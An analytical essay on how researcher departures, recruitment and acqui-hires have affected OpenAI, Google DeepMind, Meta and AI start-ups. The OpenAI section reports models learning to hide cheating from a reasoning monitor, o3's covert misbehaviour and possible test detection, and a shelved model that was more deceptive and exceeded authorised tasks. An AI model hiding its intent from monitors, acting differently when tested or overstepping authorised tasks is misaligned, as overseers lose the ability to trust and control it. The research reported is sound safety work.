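The safety researchers gave clearer reasons for leaving than most of their colleagues who left. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his Superalignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests.

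Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, counted about 30 people at OpenAI working on the safety of future, highly capable AI systems, of whom about 16 remained by August. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato and Schulman among those who left. Kokotajlo said the exits were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish.

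Kokotajlo was strongly critical of OpenAI, and his count is approximate. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation. In October 2024 it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for advanced AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, also left. The Mission Alignment team, which Altman had created for Achiam during the September 2024 reshuffle, lasted until February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had dismissed its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. The heads of safety and ethics were among the executives who left in August.

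Safety research continued at OpenAI. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. Two of them, Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, helped write *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). In its experiments, a model that monitored another model's written reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing its intent. The result influenced how other labs treat written reasoning.

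In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a method for training models not to deceive users. It reduced o3's covert misbehaviour from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, although some of the improvement may have come from o3 detecting that it was being tested.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

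The decision is evidence that safety staff could still stop a release. It is less reassuring about alignment research, because OpenAI had trained a model it couldn't trust. If poor alignment can keep a finished model off the market, departures that leave too few people who can fix it will slow the whole lab. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the researchers who left would have prevented this failure.

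The sequence of events suggests that OpenAI's safety research had weakened before most of the researchers left. Leike complained about compute while he was still running the team, and Kokotajlo had doubts about the company's culture before the board crisis of November 2023. If both men had stayed under the same conditions, safety research might not have moved much faster. Their departures probably did further damage, since OpenAI broke up the team that Leike and Sutskever had led instead of appointing new leaders. OpenAI's later papers suggest that it could still do safety research, but the number of papers is a poor guide to how much a better-supported team might have achieved.

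### Google's lag and recovery before 2026

Cause and effect are similarly hard to separate at Google. The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost every modern language model. All eight of its authors eventually left the company. Illia Polosukhin left in 2017, Aidan Gomez in 2019, and Llion Jones in 2023. The other five, Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Noam Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser, left in 2021. Kaiser joined OpenAI and worked on its reasoning models.

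Seven of the eight had therefore left before ChatGPT made Google look slow. Losing the inventors of the technology may not explain why Google fell behind, because it could still build a leading model at a time when it had no comparable chatbot on the market. In April 2022 it presented PaLM, a language model with about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and better results on most of the standard tests. Shazeer had contributed to PaLM before he left, so it was not entirely the work of those who stayed.

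Kahn (2026) recounts in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Shazeer had helped Google build the chatbot LaMDA by 2021 and left in frustration when the company was slow to turn it into a product. Kan and colleagues say that Google feared disrupting its main business. Google also divided its researchers and compute between two rival laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in April 2023.

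In Shazeer's case at least, Google's caution came before his resignation, which suggests that the way Google was run partly caused both the departures and the delay in releasing products. Google must have lost some ideas when so many inventors left, and several of them founded competitors, but caution and division explain the delay more directly.

Google caught up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached first place on Chatbot Arena in March 2025. According to Kan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world that November, and Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response. The recovery shows that a rich lab can return to the front after years of losing top researchers, but not that Google could manage without them, because it had brought Shazeer back in 2024 and made him a technical lead of Gemini alongside Vinyals and Jeff Dean.

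### Google's exits in 2026

Shazeer left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Days later John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Gemini researchers Jonas Adler, who worked on coding, and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on pre-training, were also about to join Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026).

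Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 5% on the Monday after the first two announcements. The Next Web put the loss at roughly 6%, or more than $245 billion, and attributed it to Jumper's exit alone. But Jumper is best known for his work on proteins, and Fortune's headlines around the same date attributed a sharp worldwide market fall to interest rates. His exit may therefore not explain the whole fall in Alphabet's shares, which shows at most that investors were worried.

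Google suffered a larger loss on August 5, when Dean, who had spent 27 years there, left with Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. Within two months, Gemini had lost all three technical leads who had been in charge since 2024. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Demis Hassabis also gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind on August 5. His replacement, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had been at the lab for 13 years and had started its deep learning team.

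Google had already fallen behind its rivals two months before Shazeer left. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, against 53 for Anthropic's best model and 51 for OpenAI's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By April, its rivals had moved ahead, and co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster, according to sources in The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026).

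Google's next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June but never arrived. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models. In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the index.

Two days after the August exits, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's odds of producing a leading model again had "dropped to zero". They mainly blamed bureaucracy, the departure of many of Gemini's best reinforcement learning researchers, and Google's decision to sell more than a fifth of its new AI chips directly to Anthropic through the end of 2027, rather than the loss of Dean or Shazeer. The Next Web also reported that Google's researchers had to queue for chips, which would slow their work and give them a reason to leave.

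Google proved the forecast wrong in less than twelve weeks. On September 30 it released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. The model tied with GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon, also available only to selected users, took first place with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It led on four of the nine tests and came second in a separate ranking of coding agents, an area where Google had usually been weak. By November 18 Anthropic and OpenAI had overtaken Carbon, and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third with 61 points.

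This is strong evidence against a quick collapse. A lab that had lost its technical leads and reportedly much of its reinforcement learning staff went from tenth place to first in eight weeks and released four models in seven weeks. The evidence is strongest for post-training. Golberg (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* that Kavukcuoglu confirmed in September that Gemini 4 had reached that stage, so Google did at least the last part of post-training after the exits.

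In July, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* announced that pre-training for Gemini 4 had begun. Dean, Vinyals and Le still worked at Google then and had time to influence the run's design, as did Shazeer and Pritzel before they left in June. According to Decrypt, Google attributed Argon's unusually good score partly to more compute, which could have hidden a loss of research skill.

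Gemini 4 is therefore weak evidence of how good Google's later models will be. Its success shows that the remaining staff could finish an ambitious project and improve it quickly. It will be clearer whether they can also choose a good next project when Google releases a model that it designed and pre-trained entirely after August 2026.

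## Whether hiring and buying researchers has raised performance

If a lab slows down when key researchers leave, it should speed up when key researchers join. Since 2024 several companies have hired researchers from one another or bought start-ups to get them, which provides a rough test. If a lab doesn't speed up after such hires, that is only weak evidence that key researchers don't matter, since they may do worse away from their old colleagues and code. A speedup is also hard to credit to the new researchers, because companies that pay for famous researchers tend to buy more chips and data at the same time.

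### How well performance travels

The best evidence on stars who change employers comes from stock analysts on Wall Street. Investors rate them every year, so their standing before and after a move is easy to compare. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Those who switched banks did about 20% worse on average and had not recovered five years later.

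In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda found that analysts' performance fell most when they moved alone or to a bank with weaker resources. Those who brought colleagues or joined a stronger bank showed no significant decline.

By this logic, a researcher who leaves OpenAI without colleagues for a start-up with few chips should perform much worse there, while a group that moves together to a well-resourced lab should perform almost as well as before. Differences in resources probably matter even more in AI than among analysts, who need hardly any equipment.

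### Meta's losses and its hiring campaign

Meta had lost many of its own researchers before it began buying researchers from other companies. Fourteen people wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Llama, Meta's family of openly released language models. Johnivan (2025) reported in *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* that eleven of them had left by May 2025. Five of the fourteen went to Mistral, a Paris start-up with former Meta researchers among its founders, according to Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. Others joined Anthropic, Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab.

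Meta's Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and AllMind reported that concerns about performance had delayed its largest version, Behemoth. Meta also had no reasoning model. These problems look like an effect of losing researchers, although Meta released both Llama 2 and Llama 3 during the period of departures, which CryptoRank dates from January 2023 to early 2025. Either the departures took two years to affect Meta's models, or something else went wrong with Llama 4.

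Meta responded that summer by paying $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. It put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then hired four OpenAI researchers at once, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren, as Fortune (2025) reported in June. A month later, Fortune reported that more than a dozen OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months. Zhao, a main contributor to o1, became the division's chief scientist.

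*Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen said Meta had set aside $10 billion for talent. Ruoming Pang, who had managed Apple's foundation models, received a package from Meta reportedly worth more than $200 million. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a Meta offer that could have reached $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price, then joined some months later for an undisclosed sum, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026). Some later articles give the $1.5 billion as his actual pay.

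One recruit, Ethan Knight, left the core research team within a month. News reports also listed Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal as departures, but Meta told The Verge that neither had ever started work in that team, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The Financial Times reported that Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork before Meta gave him his title, but Meta told The Decoder that he had held a leadership role from the start.

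Pang left Meta for OpenAI after seven months (Observer, *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI*, 2026). Tulloch waited until Meta had launched its new models and assistant before announcing his exit in September 2026, according to Albergotti (*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026).

Meta also lost experienced engineers while it was hiring. The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* reports that Bert Maher, who had spent twelve years at Meta and worked on PyTorch, the software that many labs use to train models, left for Anthropic. Such departures offset some of the expertise Meta gained by hiring.

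### Meta's results since the campaign

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring began. It was a reasoning model, which Meta had lacked. By September, an improved version, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder Full tied for second in October, according to Alex Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

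Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index with harder and more private tests, and Meta's position got worse. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Google took sixth, though Meta's Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 in November.

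Muse Wonder does better with users, coming fourth in Arena's blind votes in the week to November 22, behind three Gemini 4 models and ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure which answers people prefer, so a model can do well in them and still be weaker at long or difficult tasks. Together, the rankings put Meta much closer to the frontier than it was in 2025, but not in the lead.

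Meta explains its models' improvement mostly in terms of scale and organisation. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a fourteen-month overhaul in which the company rebuilt its training software from first principles. Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, and attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models.

More compute can't be the whole explanation. Meta already owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips when Llama 4 disappointed, and Behemoth had performance problems despite its size. Better data may have helped, since Meta now had close ties to Scale AI. Better management may also have helped, although the Financial Times reported tension between Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, over how fast to push towards superintelligence.

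Meta went from having no reasoning model to having a competitive one. This is the best evidence that the recruits mattered, because several of them had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. It is still uncertain evidence, since DeepSeek and Google had built reasoning models without hiring Zhao, and Meta's existing staff might have done the same, perhaps later. The hires probably sped up a recovery that also needed the chips and the new software.

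OpenAI remained one of the top two or three labs after losing these people. Meta's gain was easier to see than OpenAI's loss, as one would expect if a method helps a lab most when the lab doesn't already have it.

### The start-ups of former OpenAI leaders

Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Daniel Gross, its co-founder and chief executive, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever replaced him. By January 2026 the company had not released a model. Sutskever had said it might not release anything before a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful AI safer, so the lack of a product is partly deliberate.

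Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Kahn and Goldman call this the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. In October the company released its first product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt open models to particular tasks. Tinker was still the company's only product in January 2026, when there were already reports of talks about a $50 billion valuation.

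The company found it harder to keep its founders than to raise money. Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion for it, and after Murati refused, Meta recruited her colleagues one by one. By April 2026, five of the founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in July, and Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Zoph and Luke Metz, who had returned to OpenAI in January, left again in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta.

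According to Kahn and Goldman, people left because the start-ups could not match large companies' cash offers, had riskier shares, and had trouble getting enough chips. A former OpenAI researcher told them that an unclear product plan had also frustrated some Thinking Machines staff, although the company had since dealt with this.

Neither company is much evidence that a few exceptional people can reach the frontier by themselves. It is early to judge them, since Anthropic needed more than three years to pass GPT-4. But a good team evidently does not need OpenAI's former leaders, because the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models without drawing on the same pool of researchers, as Kahn and Goldman point out.

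The valuations are weaker evidence of how much OpenAI lost than they appear to be. Investors in a start-up are paying for a small chance of a very large return. A 5% chance of building a company worth $300 billion is worth $15 billion on average, even though failure is by far the most likely outcome. Investors may also expect a larger company to buy the start-up for its staff, which would limit their losses. The price they pay therefore reflects what they think a founder might do with billions of dollars and a new team. OpenAI's loss depends instead on who was left there to do the founder's old job.

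### Buying a company for its staff

Large companies have also recruited researchers through acqui-hires. In the four best-known deals, the buyer hired the start-up's leaders and paid to license its technology, and the start-up survived. The prices below come from press reports.

| Deal | Reported price | People obtained | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | MAI-1-preview, a language model that ranked 13th on Arena in August 2025 |
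| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | $330 million | David Luan, other co-founders and part of the staff | Nova Act, an agent that operates a web browser, in March 2025 |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 others | Shazeer helped lead Gemini, which reached first place on Arena in March 2025 |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | Antigravity, a coding tool, in November 2025 |

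Google paid by far the most per person, around $85 million at Character.AI and $57 million at Windsurf, while Microsoft paid roughly $9 million. The researchers themselves cost less than these figures, because the money also paid for licences and compensated investors.

Google also got the best results. It wanted Shazeer in particular, and within eight months of his return Gemini led the users' ranking. But he joined a lab that already had its own chips, a merged research organisation and two other technical leads. Microsoft and Amazon were building up their model teams from a weaker position. The difference in results fits both Groysberg's finding that stars do better at stronger firms and the simpler explanation that Google would have caught up anyway.

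The Windsurf deal is easier to connect with a product, because Mohan's group worked on Antigravity. Gemini 4 Neon, using Antigravity, scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent index in November 2026, matching Anthropic's best results at about half the cost or less. The score depends on the model as well as the tool, so the Windsurf staff deserve only part of the credit.

None of these deals guaranteed that the researchers would stay. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, after 22 months. *Predictable Exodus*, J. Daniel Kim's study of American start-ups, found that 33% of employees who joined a company through an acquisition left within a year, compared with 12% of similar regular hires. Kim argues that acquired workers leave more often because they never chose their new employer. That applies less to researchers who negotiate their own offers, so turnover after an acqui-hire may be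 lower, at least among the leaders.

### What retention tactics say about the labs' fears

Labs spend heavily to stop people from leaving. The Verge reported that in August 2025 OpenAI promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, ranging from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions and paid over two years. New OpenAI employees also once had to work for a year before earning their first shares. The company cut this wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December. Employees who leave early now forfeit less, so the main purpose of this change must have been to attract recruits.

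The exit terms that Branwen criticised were harsher. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested shares. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox made them public, and Altman said it had never taken anyone's shares. The terms protected OpenAI's reputation more than its research, since they did not stop anyone from working for a competitor.

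Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for six months or, for some senior researchers, a year. DeepMind kept paying them during that time, though they did no work. California, where most of its American rivals are based, does not enforce such clauses. A bonus might be meant to protect a lab's own projects, but these payments delay a rival's use of what the researcher knows and perhaps deter others from leaving.

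Other actions by the labs support the same conclusion. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the stricter publication rules may have made the lab less attractive to researchers. OpenAI hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz back from Thinking Machines, and a former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had seen a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising.

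Labs may therefore pay millions to keep someone whose departure would hardly slow their own work. The large sums show that managers think researchers are valuable to their own lab or to a rival, and much of the benefit of keeping them may be that a rival can't hire them.

### Who gains and who loses people

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. According to Nolan, it found that in the third quarter of 2026 DeepMind hired about two such people for each one who left, down from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

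These ratios favour labs that are growing quickly. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction q of the original number leaves, then

hires per departure = 1 + g / q

Faster growth raises a lab's ratio of hires to departures. If two labs each lose 10% of their staff, one that grows by 20% hires 3 people per departure, and one that doubles in size hires 11. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Combined with the ratios for 2025, these rates imply that departures equalled about 21% of the initial staff at OpenAI and 7% at Anthropic. The calculation is rough, because the growth rates are averages over several years, but it suggests that Anthropic's advantage is not just a result of faster growth.

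SignalFire's two-year retention rates, published in 2025, put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of Meta, which had kept 64% of its people. Zeki's ratios rank these three labs in the same order. The two sources disagree about DeepMind, which was a close second to Anthropic in SignalFire's data but last in Zeki's. Timing may explain this, because Zeki's latest ratio for DeepMind includes its 2026 losses and SignalFire's figures predate them.

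The percentages Nolan cites from Zeki's data don't necessarily mean that DeepMind lost more language-model specialists than it gained. Specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, which Nolan reports as a net loss. If DeepMind hired two people for each departure, 100 departures would include about 19 specialists and the 200 new employees about 31. DeepMind would then have gained specialists even as their share of the staff fell. The new specialists may be less experienced, which a head count cannot show. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so its data may omit some of the leaders whose exits worried investors most.

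The figures did not predict DeepMind's next results either. Fortune published the figures in late August, and two months later Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index.

### Whether talent brings success or follows it

Even a close correlation between hiring and performance would not prove that the hires caused the performance, because researchers prefer to join labs that are already doing well. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that they and their colleagues were frustrated with Google's place in the AI race and attracted by shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which might soon go public. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new people are coming for the money instead of the mission. Anthropic's 22 hires per departure may therefore be largely a result of its success.

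Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to cause and effect in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*. They used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers who moved between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages:

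PR(i) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 × Σⱼ PR(j) × w(j,i) / s(j)

Here n is the number of companies, w(j,i) is the number of AI workers who moved from company j to company i in a year, and s(j) is the number who left j for any company in the network. A company scores higher if it hires more workers or hires them from companies that score highly themselves.

A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of this score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the next year, after controlling for assets, cash and the number of AI and other employees. The link with earnings was weaker and not clearly different from zero. Li and colleagues also matched each company whose rank had jumped suddenly with a similar company whose rank had not. Over the following years, the companies that had jumped became about 10% more valuable than their matches. Their revenue also rose, but the evidence for higher profits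 was inconclusive.

The matching rules out some alternative explanations, since the two groups had followed similar paths before the jump. It cannot rule out that researchers and investors were both responding to good news they heard at the same time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded, and ends in the year ChatGPT was released. The study's main outcome is again a valuation, which has the same weakness as the valuations of Sutskever's and Murati's companies.

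Meta's 2025 hiring campaign avoids part of this problem. Meta's last major model had disappointed, so recruits were not joining a lab that was already doing well, and Meta had to attract them with money and chips. Its later recovery is therefore better evidence that hiring helps than Anthropic's rise is, although the new data centre and rebuilt software arrived at the same time as the recruits.
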